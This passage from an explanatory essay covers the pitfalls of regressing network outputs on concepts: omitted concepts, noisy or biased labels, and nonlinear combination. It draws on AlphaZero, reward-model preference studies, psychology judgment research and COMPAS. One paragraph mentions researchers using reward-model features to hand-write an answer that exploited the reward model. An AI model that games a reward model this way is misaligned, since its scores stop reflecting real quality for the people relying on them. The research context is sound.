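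A regression on piece counts leaves out mobility, king safety and everything else about where the pieces stand, so the piece weights absorb part of their effect. Some of that effect belongs in the weights. A queen is worth so much because it can move and attack so freely, and a player who loses the queen loses those options too. The queen's weight should therefore include their value if it is meant to measure how far AlphaZero's evaluation falls when the queen comes off the board.

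Some omitted concepts change a piece's weight even though they aren't part of its value. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) points out that players sacrifice material for an attack or a lasting positional advantage. In human games, a player who is a pawn down is therefore likely to have more compensation than a player whose pawn was removed at random. Compensation raises the evaluation and goes together with having fewer pawns, so leaving it out of the regression makes the pawn's weight too low. Measuring the other pieces in pawns means dividing by that weight, which inflates their values. If a queen were really worth 9 pawns and the omission lowered only the pawn's weight, by a fifth, the queen would appear to be worth 11.25 pawns.

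Agreement with the textbook values is only weak evidence against such errors. Those values are also averages over positions that arise in play, so they may contain the same errors.

Tomašev and colleagues had already derived piece values with almost the same formula. Instead of the value head's output, they predicted the results of games that AlphaZero played against itself, 10,000 of them at about one second per move. They also trained AlphaZero on nine variants of chess and repeated the calculation for each. In pawns, some of the results were:

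| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

A knight moves the same way under all four sets of rules, but its value falls from 3.05 pawns in ordinary chess to 1.8 when pawns can move sideways. Moving sideways makes pawns more mobile, and because the regression has no term for mobility, this raises the pawn's weight and lowers every other piece's value in pawns. The bishop's small lead over the knight in ordinary chess may have a similar cause. Players usually value a pair of bishops slightly more than two single ones, and a regression with no term for the pair includes that bonus in the bishop's weight.

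### Why the choice of error mattered

Tomašev and colleagues minimised squared errors, but McGrath and colleagues minimised absolute errors because they found that minimising squared errors systematically underestimated the piece weights. Minimising squared errors pulls a prediction toward the average output, and minimising absolute errors toward the median.

Suppose that when a player is a rook ahead, the network's evaluation is 0.9 in 80% of positions and −0.5 in the other 20%, where the opponent is about to win material back. The average is 0.62, so minimizing squared errors gives the rook a weight of 0.73 after undoing the tanh. The median is 0.9, so minimizing absolute errors gives it a weight of 1.47.

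Pending captures are a plausible source of the discrepancy in AlphaZero, because a piece count taken in the middle of an exchange is misleading. The researchers found such captures in another part of the study, among the largest errors of a linear probe for the total score given by Stockfish 8, an engine with a hand-written evaluation. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be recaptured as part of an exchange.

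AlphaZero's network always gives the same evaluation for the same input. If a regression included everything the network responds to and combined it correctly, minimizing either kind of error would give the same weights and fit the evaluations exactly. The difference between the two sets of weights is a sign that the regression left something out or used the wrong formula. Calling the weights "underestimated" also assumes a standard. If that standard was the textbook piece values, the later agreement with those values is less impressive than it looks.

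### Six concepts from Stockfish

The second regression replaced piece counts with six of Stockfish's scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The researchers divided each score by its standard deviation. The weights on material and space were the first to differ clearly from zero, after 2,000 training steps. The weights on king safety, threats and mobility did not grow substantially until about 32,000 steps. Later in training, the weight on material fell as the weight on king safety rose. ChessBase, the chess publisher whose archive supplied the positions, presented the weights as "estimates of what AlphaZero values in a position".

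The six concepts still leave out a lot, including Stockfish's scores for pawn structure and for passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can block or capture on their way to promotion. A player with a passed pawn often has an extra pawn, so the regression may attribute some of the passed pawn's effect to material.

Omitted concepts also make the decline in the weight on material hard to interpret. The network may have come to rely on material less. Or its response to material may have stayed the same while it learned to respond to a concept missing from the regression, such as long-term compensation, that tends to accompany a material deficit. That would also lower the weight on material.

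An R² for each stage of training would show whether the six concepts accounted for more or less of the evaluation as training progressed. But McGrath and colleagues report no R² or test error for either regression in the preprint or in the main text of the journal article. The R² values they do report are for probes, and a concept can be perfectly predictable from the activations and still account for little of the evaluation.

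The chosen concepts seem to have missed a good deal. The researchers warn that their approach can overlook anything outside those concepts. They also used a method that finds recurring patterns in the activations without a list of concepts, and most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. A later project, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), searches the network for concepts that people lack, on the grounds that studying it through human concepts limits what one can discover.

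Stockfish adds a correction called imbalance to the material score for combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops. Its weight in the preprint was small and negative, but the sign probably does not mean that AlphaZero marks down positions with favourable combinations. The material and imbalance scores both come from the piece counts, and the weight on imbalance applies with material held fixed. As the formula for two correlated concepts showed, a concept that rises with the output can still get a negative weight when the regression also includes a closely related concept. The journal article, which averages over three separately trained networks, describes the weight as approximately zero. Probe results also support this reading, since probes could recover imbalance from early layers of the network but not from the last layer before the value head.

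### How strong would a missing concept have to be?

A researcher who cannot measure a missing concept can still calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn a result. This is sensitivity analysis. A popular version by Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), which *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes and extends, uses two shares:

- h, the share of the listed concept's variation that the missing concept accounts for
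- s, the share of the output's unexplained variation that the missing concept accounts for

With one listed concept, the size of the bias is then

bias = √(s × h / (1 − h)) × (standard deviation of the regression's errors) / (standard deviation of the listed concept)

With more listed concepts, h and both standard deviations refer to what remains after accounting for the others.

In the invented example with helpfulness alone, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.66. A missing concept would reduce the true weight on helpfulness from 0.9 to 0 with any of these combinations:

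| Share of the variation in helpfulness (h) | Share of the unexplained variation in the score (s) |
|---|---|
| 65% | 100% |
| 72% | 72% |
| 81% | 43% |
| 90% | 20% |

Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value is the point where the two shares are equal, here 72%. Few hidden influences are that strong, but length, in the third row, is one of them. Concepts for judging text often overlap this much, so a threshold that would be reassuring in other fields may not be reassuring here.

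Overlap can also add more bias than the share s can, because s cannot exceed 1, while h / (1 − h) grows without limit as the overlap approaches 100%. *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (2009) likewise finds that the bias depends more on a missing variable's overlap with the listed one than on its link with the outcome, although researchers measure the overlap less often.

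The top row of the table, where s is 100%, is what Cinelli and Hazlett treat as an extreme scenario. For a neural network it is the natural one to consider, because the input fully determines the output, so everything missing from the regression, taken together, accounts for all of the unexplained variation. The only unknown is how much this remainder overlaps with the listed concept. The overlap needed to bring the weight to zero equals the listed concept's partial R², which is the share it explains of the variation that the other listed concepts leave unexplained. The example has no other listed concepts, so the partial R² is the R² of 65%.

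This matters most in large datasets, where even tiny effects can be statistically significant. With 100,000 inputs, a weight can be ten standard errors from zero while its concept has a partial R² of only 0.1%. The robustness value is then about 3%. If the combined remainder accounted for 0.1% of the variation in that concept, the true weight could be zero.

These formulas are for ordinary linear regression. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) reports that Chernozhukov and colleagues derived similar bounds in 2022 for models that need not be linear. In both cases, the calculation gives only how strong the missing concept must be. Someone still has to judge whether such a concept is plausible, and *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists this difficulty among the field's open problems. One option is to ask whether any missing concept could be as strong as a measured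 one, such as length. But as *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* explains, there are many ways to define relative strength, and each leads to a different check. The answers also depend on which concepts the researcher measured.

### Finding missing concepts automatically

Researchers can try to find unknown concepts instead of reasoning about them. An early method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), derives written principles that explain people's choices between pairs of answers. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) used a language model to extract 4,469 preferences from such comparisons, then merged them into 21 categories. Merging removes much of the overlap that would make the regression weights unstable, but it also loses detail.

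Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, combine automatic discovery with a regression. They studied seven datasets of choices between answers, of the kind that developers use to train reward models. The method has three steps:

1. A standard text model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair.
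2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". A second language model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the resulting labels correlate significantly with its activity.
3. For each remaining feature, a regression predicts which answer people chose from that feature and the difference in length.

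Nobody has to think of the concepts in advance, and a prepared list could easily have missed some of the results. On LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. Many of those refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning answer was often the unsafe one. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these votes, choosing those where the refusal feature was strongest, and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no loss on other tests. The feature had therefore identified votes that affected what a reward model learned.

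The list is still incomplete. Movva and colleagues compared the features' predictions with those of a reward model trained directly on each dataset. The features had an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Averaged over the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They achieved 84% of the improvement of a predictor that used all the numbers from the text model. More than half of the shortfall therefore arose before the autoencoder was applied, because the text model's numbers lacked information that the reward model could use. Factual correctness is one likely gap. The researchers thought the numbers were unlikely to capture it, and partly for that reason excluded questions with objectively right answers.

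Even when a concept is found, its weight can still suffer from omitted-variable bias. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 34 points. The annotators were probably not hostile to environmentalism, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. In the formula, relevance has a positive weight and a negative slope on sustainability, so leaving relevance out lowers the weight on sustainability.

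The method also found a related feature in the same dataset: direct, on-topic answers had a predicted win rate 36 points higher. But each regression included only length and one discovered feature, so the estimate for sustainability did not control for relevance. Movva and colleagues note that their features may not cause people's choices, and that a reward model trained on these data could learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant. One could test a trained reward model for this by rewriting answers so that only their treatment of sustainability changes.

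Other researchers look for features inside the scoring network itself, so they don't depend on a separate text model. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* trains autoencoders on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter reward model and finds the features that most raise or lower its score. The researchers used these features to write an answer by hand that exploited the reward model. *SparseRM* (2025) uses a similar technique to build a new reward model. It selects directions in a language model's activations that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, then trains a small network to turn an answer's position along those directions into a score.

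Features found in this way still need names, and a name may describe its feature only loosely. In Movva and colleagues' second step, 300 pairs are enough for a weak correlation between a description and its feature's activity to count as significant. Even after a strict correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 would pass. A feature labelled "uses emojis" might therefore mostly track something else.

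## What happens when the concept scores are poor measures?

A feature whose label describes it only loosely is a badly measured concept, and bad measurement can distort the weights even when no concept is missing from the list. The simplest kind of measurement error is random noise. Suppose the researcher in the invented example has no word counts and asks people to rate how long each answer looks:

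measured length = length + error

The error in measured length has a variance of 0.25 and is unrelated to everything else. True length has a variance of 1, so measured length has a variance of 1.25, and 1/1.25 = 80% of its variation comes from true length. This share is the measure's reliability. Psychologists conventionally accept a reliability of about 0.8 for a questionnaire scale and often get only about 0.4 from a single question, according to Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*.

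### How credit leaks to a correlated concept

If length is the only concept in the regression, the noise in its scores pulls its weight toward zero, from 1 to 0.8. When two concepts correlate, however, noise in one can strengthen the other's apparent relationship with the output. Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, warn that the familiar single-concept case can mislead people into thinking that noise only weakens apparent relationships.

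In the invented example, the part of true length that helpfulness cannot predict has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Helpfulness can't predict any of the noise, so the corresponding part of measured length has a variance of 0.19 + 0.25 = 0.44. Less than half of what measured length adds to helpfulness is therefore real, and its weight shrinks to that fraction:

weight on length = 0.19 / 0.44 = 0.43

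This leaves 57% of length's effect unaccounted for. Since length rises by 0.9 for each unit of helpfulness, helpfulness picks up

weight on helpfulness = 0.9 × (1 − 0.43) = 0.51

It is the formula for omitted-variable bias again, with 57% of length left out instead of all of it. For a reliability of α and a correlation of r, the two weights are

weight on length = α(1 − r²) / (1 − αr²)

weight on helpfulness = r(1 − α) / (1 − αr²)

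| Reliability of the length score | Weight on length | Weight on helpfulness | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

These are the weights in an unlimited sample, so more data would not correct them. At a reliability of 0.8, the regression wrongly ranks helpfulness above length. Standardizing the noisy length score raises its weight to 0.48, which is still below helpfulness's 0.51. R² falls only from 0.80 to 0.71, and a researcher who doesn't know that 0.80 was attainable has no reason to suspect a problem.

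How much noise distorts the weights depends on which concept's scores are noisy. If length is measured exactly and helpfulness is noisy, the regression still gives length a weight of 1 and helpfulness a weight of 0, because helpfulness has no effect that could be wrongly attributed to length.

### How often this produces a false finding

Controlling for a badly measured concept leaves some of its influence behind, which epidemiologists call residual confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. Across 120 days, their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. After controlling for these ratings, the link between ice cream sales and deaths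 was still statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

They also calculated how often a concept with no effect of its own would pass the usual test, which should let through 5% of such concepts. In these cases, both concepts have the same reliability, and the confounding concept has the same correlation with the tested concept as with the outcome:

| Sample size | Each correlation | False positives at reliability 0.4 | False positives at reliability 0.8 |
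|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The error rate rises down the table even though the correlations get weaker, because large samples make even small leaks detectable, and concept regressions often use tens of thousands of inputs. The rate is usually highest when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7, since very noisy scores hide both real and false effects.

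Brunner and Austin simulated 75 million datasets and found high error rates even with measures more reliable than most in social science. In the cases closest to the invented example, two concepts correlated at 0.9 and both were measured with a reliability of 0.9, but only one affected the outcome, accounting for 75% of its variation. The concept with no effect still passed the test in 60% of samples of 100 and 94% of samples of 250.

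Noise in one concept's scores can even reverse the sign of another concept's estimated weight. In another simulation, the researchers gave the confounding concept a weight of 1 and a reliability of only 0.5, and varied the other concept's true weight from −1 to 0. The estimate of that weight tended to be positive when the true weight was between about −0.76 and 0. By the same algebra as above, a true weight of −0.5 would be estimated as about 0.24.

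The problem also affects logistic regression, which suits choices between two options. Under similarly difficult conditions, it gave a false positive in 957 of 1,000 samples. Splitting a concept into "high" and "low" discards information, which amounts to adding measurement error. Even replacing exact values with ranks led to 544 false positives in 1,000 samples.

Overlapping concepts can make one property look like two. Suppose a list includes both verbosity and elaboration, but the two scores are noisy measures of the same property. Each score carries some information about that property that the other lacks, so both can get statistically significant weights, and a researcher may conclude that the network responds to two different things. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that both weights are significant more than 65% of the time when the scores have reliabilities of 0.8, the property has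 a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and there are 300 cases.

### Corrections and their assumptions

If the researcher knows the reliability, the correction is simple. They multiply the variance of measured length by 0.8, which removes the noise and leaves the true variance of 1, and then calculate the weights as usual. In a large sample, this recovers 1 and 0. But the answer is very sensitive to the assumed reliability when the concepts correlate strongly:

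| Assumed reliability (true value 0.8) | Weight on length | Weight on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.49 | −0.44 |
| 0.7 | 2.92 | −1.73 |

If the reliability is below about 0.65, the calculation implies a correlation greater than 1 between true length and helpfulness, which is impossible. Using a reliability estimate from another dataset is also risky, because the same amount of noise makes up a larger share of the variation when the answers differ less in length.

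Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities. They tried this on two questionnaires that measure agreeableness. The two scores separately predicted people's drug use only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92, but the reliabilities estimated from the individual questions were 0.73 and 0.79.

It is better to estimate reliability from the data by measuring each concept more than once. If two length ratings have independent errors of equal size, their correlation equals their reliability. Averaging the ratings also reduces the noise, but slowly. In the invented example, bringing the weight on helpfulness below 0.05 would take 23 independent ratings per answer.

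A latent-variable model uses several measures of each concept more efficiently. It treats the true concept as a hidden variable that all its measures reflect, estimates the noise in those measures from how much they disagree, and relates the output to the hidden variable. Westfall and Yarkoni compared this approach with ordinary regression on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. For traits that both questionnaires were thought to measure, such as extraversion, they often found with ordinary regression that the two versions contributed separately to people's behaviour, but they almost never found this with latent-variable models.

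These models need larger samples because they allow for more uncertainty. In one simulation with a strong confounder, reliably detecting a modest effect (a partial correlation of 0.2) required about 200 cases when the confounder was measured perfectly, 400 when the measure's reliability was 0.8, and 2,300 when it was 0.4. Collecting human ratings for that many inputs may be the main expense in a concept regression.

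A more serious limitation is that the correction assumes errors in different measures are unrelated. Brunner and Austin recommend measuring each concept on two occasions, preferably with different methods, to make this assumption more plausible. If the two length ratings share half of their error variance, they correlate at 0.9 instead of 0.8, so the researcher corrects for too little noise and gets weights of 0.60 and 0.36. If they share all of it, the ratings agree perfectly and the correction does nothing.

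### Concepts scored by a program

A score can be a poor measure of the concept it is named after even if it has no random error. A program that counts words makes no random errors, and neither does a chess engine that gives a position the same score every time.

The threats score in the AlphaZero regression is an example. McGrath and colleagues point out that it combines the presence of threats with a subjective assessment of how much they matter. The source code of a later version, Stockfish 12, which Debian distributes with its free operating system, shows how specific these assessments are. In the middle game, a knight or bishop earns a bonus of 5 points for attacking a pawn, 89 for a rook and 79 for a queen. In the endgame, the same attacks earn 32, 119 and 162. (The AlphaZero study used Stockfish 8, whose numbers may differ.)

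AlphaZero might respond strongly to threats but rank them differently from Stockfish. Stockfish's threat score would then be an imperfect measure of what AlphaZero responds to, and the score's weight in the regression would probably be too low. Some of the missing weight could go to mobility or king safety, which also depend on the squares that pieces attack. A rise in the threat score's weight during training could mean only that AlphaZero's ranking of threats had moved closer to Stockfish's.

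McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that using Stockfish as the standard is arbitrary, since other engines, other versions of Stockfish and individual grandmasters would evaluate positions differently. One alternative is to count each type of threat separately and use the regression to estimate its worth. This removes Stockfish's evaluation from the score, but it produces a longer list of concepts that may overlap.

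### Concepts labelled by a language model

No program can count helpfulness, so researchers often ask a language model to rate it. The invented example is therefore more realistic in reverse, with an exact word count and a noisy helpfulness rating. If a reward model responds only to helpfulness and the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the regression gives helpfulness a weight of 0.43 and length a weight of 0.51. The researcher would report a bias toward long answers that the reward model doesn't have. Surface features are easy to measure exactly, so regressions are prone to giving them weight that belongs to concepts that require judgment.

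The labelling model may also be swayed by length, which is a systematic error and not random noise. Suppose its ratings follow the rule

rated helpfulness = helpfulness + 0.5 × length

and the reward model still responds only to true helpfulness. The regression recovers true helpfulness by subtracting the excess, so it gives length a weight of −0.5, and the reward model appears to penalise length. If the ratings also contain the random noise from before, the weight on length is about 0.30. The true weight is 0 in both cases, and none of the corrections for random noise would detect the labelling model's bias.

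Sometimes the same language model supplies both the concept scores and the output, as in one version of the regressions by Cao and colleagues. The model's preference for an answer might then lead it to rate that answer as less harmful. The usual corrections don't account for this, because they assume that errors in the concept scores are unrelated to the output.

Researchers commonly check a labelling model by comparing its labels with people's. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that agreement shows the labels are reliable but not that they measure the intended concept (construct validity), because the model and the people may rely on the same misleading cue. He cites work by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but with whether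 the couple exchanged contact details at only about 0.12. Both had treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, when in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. This was a single study of prediction, but people and a labelling model could similarly agree on helpfulness labels because both mistook length for helpfulness.

Labelling errors can also follow a pattern that creates a false relationship. Pita describes a study by Ashwin and colleagues in which four language models labelled 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For 10 of the 19 concepts, the errors varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed. For low educational ambition, these errors reversed the sign of a relationship. The difficulty of labelling the concepts probably doesn't explain the bias alone, because a model trained on the human labels had biased errors for only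 one of the 19.

The wording of the prompt also affects a model's labels. When GPT-4 was asked about each moral concept separately, it found only about 15% of the comments that people had labelled as being about authority, but when it was asked about all the concepts together, it applied that label far too often. Its labels for care stayed stable when the prompt changed in the same way, so researchers need to check each concept separately.

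Repeating the labelling does little to detect such errors. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) examined 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI from respondents who had also answered survey questions. A Qwen language model rated each submission's concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainability. Its ratings were almost identical across five runs (reliability above 0.99), but they correlated with the survey answers at only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability. The rights rating also correlated almost as well with the survey answer on explainability (0.16) as with the one on rights, so it barely distinguished the two concepts.

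The comparison is a stricter test than most concept regressions need. The prompt asked whether the text talked about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. Organisations may also express themselves differently in public writing than in a survey, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat the survey as the correct answer. A regression on a reward model's scores needs only a measure of some property of the text, not of its author's attitude. Still, a researcher who took 0.99 as the reliability of these ratings would make almost no correction for measurement error, however poorly the ratings measured the intended concept.

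Pita proposes breaking a concept into yes-or-no questions derived from a theory of it, and requiring the model to quote the text that supports each answer. For care, the questions include whether the text refers to suffering and whether the writer takes a moral stance toward it. A regression then combines the answers to predict human labels, and the researcher checks whether its weights match the theory. A large weight on the mention of suffering and almost none on the moral stance would suggest a shortcut. Pita leaves a full demonstration to a later paper. The quotations make individual labels easier to audit, but the check on the weights is itself a concept regression, so it could also mislead if the answers are collinear.

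## Does a good fit show that the network combines concepts as the regression does?

Even if the list of concepts is complete and every score is exact, the weights can mislead, because a linear regression assumes that the network adds the concepts up. For example, the regression treats an extra unit of helpfulness as worth the same in a short answer as in a long one. A network might instead multiply two concepts, ignore one until another passes a threshold, or respond less and less as a concept's score rises. Psychologists faced the same problem when they regressed people's judgments on the cues those people had seen, and they learned that a high R² doesn't show that people added the cues up.

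### Paramorphic representation

Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Chemical analysis may show that two crystals are both calcium carbonate, while optical tests show that one is aragonite and the other calcite. Aragonite can turn into calcite without changing composition, and mineralogists call the resulting calcite a paramorph of aragonite. Hoffman compared a regression fitted to a clinician's judgments to the chemical formula, because the regression describes the judgments correctly at one level but doesn't show what kind of process produced them.

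He illustrated this with two formulas, X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY), which give the same answer whenever X + Y is positive. If one predicts a judge perfectly, so does the other, so the fit can't show which calculation the judge performs. This doesn't affect how we interpret the weights, because both formulas respond identically to changes in X over that range. The weights can mislead when two formulas nearly agree on the sample but respond differently to a change in X.

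Hoffman also asked whether a cue that a judge ignores could gain weight by correlating with a cue that the judge uses. His example was someone who estimates intelligence from a school rating and ignores the father's IQ, although it is on the same sheet. If the father's IQ correlates with the judgment only through the school rating, then c₂ = r × c₁ in the earlier formula for two concepts, and the weight of the father's IQ is 0. Its relative weight, the measure Hoffman had introduced to deal with suppressors, is also 0.

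That equality can fail if the response to the cue in use isn't a straight line. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 0 to 100-word answers and 1 to answers of 200 or 300 words, whatever they contain, and that the three lengths are equally common. Helpfulness has no effect on the score but follows the same pattern. It averages 0 in the 100-word answers and 1 in the longer ones, with a standard deviation of 0.24 around those averages. The regression is then

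predicted score = −0.17 + 0.25 × (length in hundreds of words) + 0.5 × helpfulness

and its R² is 0.875. With both concepts in standard units, helpfulness even has the larger weight, 0.26 against 0.20. No concept is missing and every measurement is exact, but a straight line can't follow the step in the response to length, so helpfulness gets the credit for the part the line misses. If the regression had a separate term for each length, the weight on helpfulness would be 0.

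Hoffman's own data show how little a good fit reveals about the process behind a judgment. Psychologist D, who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores, said that some scores mattered to him only in pairs, or only when they were far from average. A model built to follow this description correlated at 0.88 with his ratings, but a plain linear model correlated at 0.91. Concluding from this that D's process was simpler than he believed requires assuming that the model with the higher correlation is closer to his actual rule.

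### Birnbaum's two datasets

Other psychologists made the same assumption. Hillel Einhorn found that a multiplicative model correlated better than a linear one with the job preferences of 32 out of 37 people, while Lewis Goldberg found that the linear model did better for all 29 of the clinicians he studied. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, showed that the wrong model can win such a contest even when the data contain no noise. He invented ratings of neuroticism based on two test scores, here called A and B:

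| | A = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| B = 2 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| B = 3 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |

Every number follows the rule

rating = 30 + (A − 6) × (4 − B)

A linear model correlates with these ratings at 0.930. Einhorn's multiplicative model, which multiplies a power of A by a power of B, correlates at only 0.899, although the data are perfectly multiplicative. It fits worse because it sets the natural zero points at A = 0, B = 0 and a rating of 0, when here they are 6, 4 and 30.

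The linear model has a weight of 2 on A and 1.5 on B. Under the rule, one more point on B changes the rating by 6 − A, which is 5 when A is 1, 0 when A is 6, and −2 when A is 8. The weight of 1.5 is the average of these effects over the values of A in the table. If the sample included only cases where A was 5 or less, the weight on B would double to 3 and the correlation would rise to 0.96. If A were always 7 or 8, the weight would be −1.5. Each weight is a correct average for the same rule, but none of them is the judge's priority for B.

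In Birnbaum's other dataset, each cue takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the ratings follow

rating = 14 + log₂ A + log₂ B

Each doubling of either cue adds one point, whatever the value of the other, so the effects of the cues are additive. Yet the linear model has a correlation of 0.933 and the multiplicative model 0.998. The multiplicative model fits better because fitting it involves taking logarithms of the cues, and the output here rises in proportion to those logarithms. Someone who compared only the correlations would wrongly report that the cues interact.

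Plotting the ratings against A, with a separate curve for each value of B, correctly shows whether the effects add in both cases. If they do, the curves stay the same distance apart, whether or not they are straight. In the neuroticism data, the curves are straight lines with slopes of 3, 2 and 1 that cross at A = 6. In the other dataset they bend, but neighbouring curves are always one point apart. A correlation depends both on whether the response to each cue is straight and on whether the effects of the cues add, while the plot shows the two separately.

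Functional measurement, a method developed by Norman Anderson, turns the plot into a statistical test. The researcher collects judgments for every combination of cue values and uses the average judgment for each value to estimate what it is worth to the judge, rather than using the cues' given values. An analysis of variance then tests whether anything beyond noise remains after adding up these estimates. Only noise remains if the judge adds the cues, whereas multiplying them leaves a pattern of straight lines that fan out.

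Goldberg suggested comparing more models instead. Birnbaum replied that one of Goldberg's five models would have fitted the logarithmic data perfectly, but that none would have identified the rule behind the neuroticism ratings. Every rescaling of a cue or of the output counts as a new model, so the number of possible models is unlimited.

A network's output scale can bend the curves. The tanh in AlphaZero's value head, for example, squeezes large advantages together. Curves that converge therefore don't prove that concepts interact, but curves that cross do, because no rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs can uncross them. The test also requires combinations of concepts that may be rare in a natural dataset, such as long, unhelpful answers.

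### Why linear models predict so well

Linear models often fit well even when the true rule contains nothing but products. Suppose that an output is the product of two independent concepts, each with an average of m and a standard deviation of s. Writing each concept as its average plus a deviation, x or y, gives

(m + x)(m + y) = m² + m × x + m × y + x × y

Only x × y is out of a linear model's reach, so

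R² = 2m² / (2m² + s²)

If each concept's average is three times its standard deviation, R² is 0.95. If each average is 0, R² is 0, because raising one concept then raises the output when the other is positive and lowers it when the other is negative.

Dawes explains in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that, in general, linear models predict well when higher values of each cue go with higher values of the outcome, whatever the other cues are. He adds that people are good at choosing and coding cues that behave this way. In one experiment he describes, the worth of an ellipse depended on its size, eccentricity and greyness. The formula multiplied these cues in pairs and added the three products, with no separate term for any single cue. An equally weighted sum of the three cues still correlated at 0.97 with the true worth.

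Collinearity, as shown earlier, makes predictions insensitive to the weights, but predictions are somewhat insensitive to them even when the concepts are uncorrelated. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y express opposite priorities, yet they correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this by choosing weights at random except for their signs. In predicting students' grades at the University of Illinois, the random models had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual grades, compared with 0.50 for regressions fitted to human judges. So the accuracy of those regressions did not show that they had captured anything special about how the judges weighed the cues.

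In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg analysed 29 clinicians' judgments of whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic, based on 11 scores from a personality test. Many clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores. Linear models nevertheless correlated at about 0.77 with the typical clinician's judgments, and they predicted the patients' diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did (correlations of 0.31 against 0.28). A model applies its weights consistently, without the day-to-day variation in a clinician's judgment.

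However, in six of the seven groups of patients, the clinicians' departures from the linear models of their judgments were, on average, slightly informative about the diagnosis, in ways that no linear formula could capture. So a model can be more accurate than the person it describes and still miss part of what that person knows. Goldberg wrote that people had used such models, "probably somewhat inappropriately", to explain how clinicians combine cues, though few disputed the models' power to predict.

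Predictive power is enough for many purposes. Dawes wanted universities to use linear models in admissions because they predicted better than committees did, and for that it doesn't matter how a committee member thinks. Hoffman likewise held that a model of a judge doesn't have to resemble the judge's mental process. A developer can also use a concept regression to quickly estimate how a reward model will score ordinary answers, but that doesn't justify reading the regression's weights as the reward model's priorities.

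### The COMPAS dispute

How a regression handles a single feature can affect an important public conclusion. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica examined COMPAS, the risk-scoring program that Fisher and colleagues also modelled. It fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a defendant's score was above "low" from race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. Being Black had a coefficient of 0.477, about seven times its standard error. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, and wrote in its main story that the test had "isolated the effect of race".

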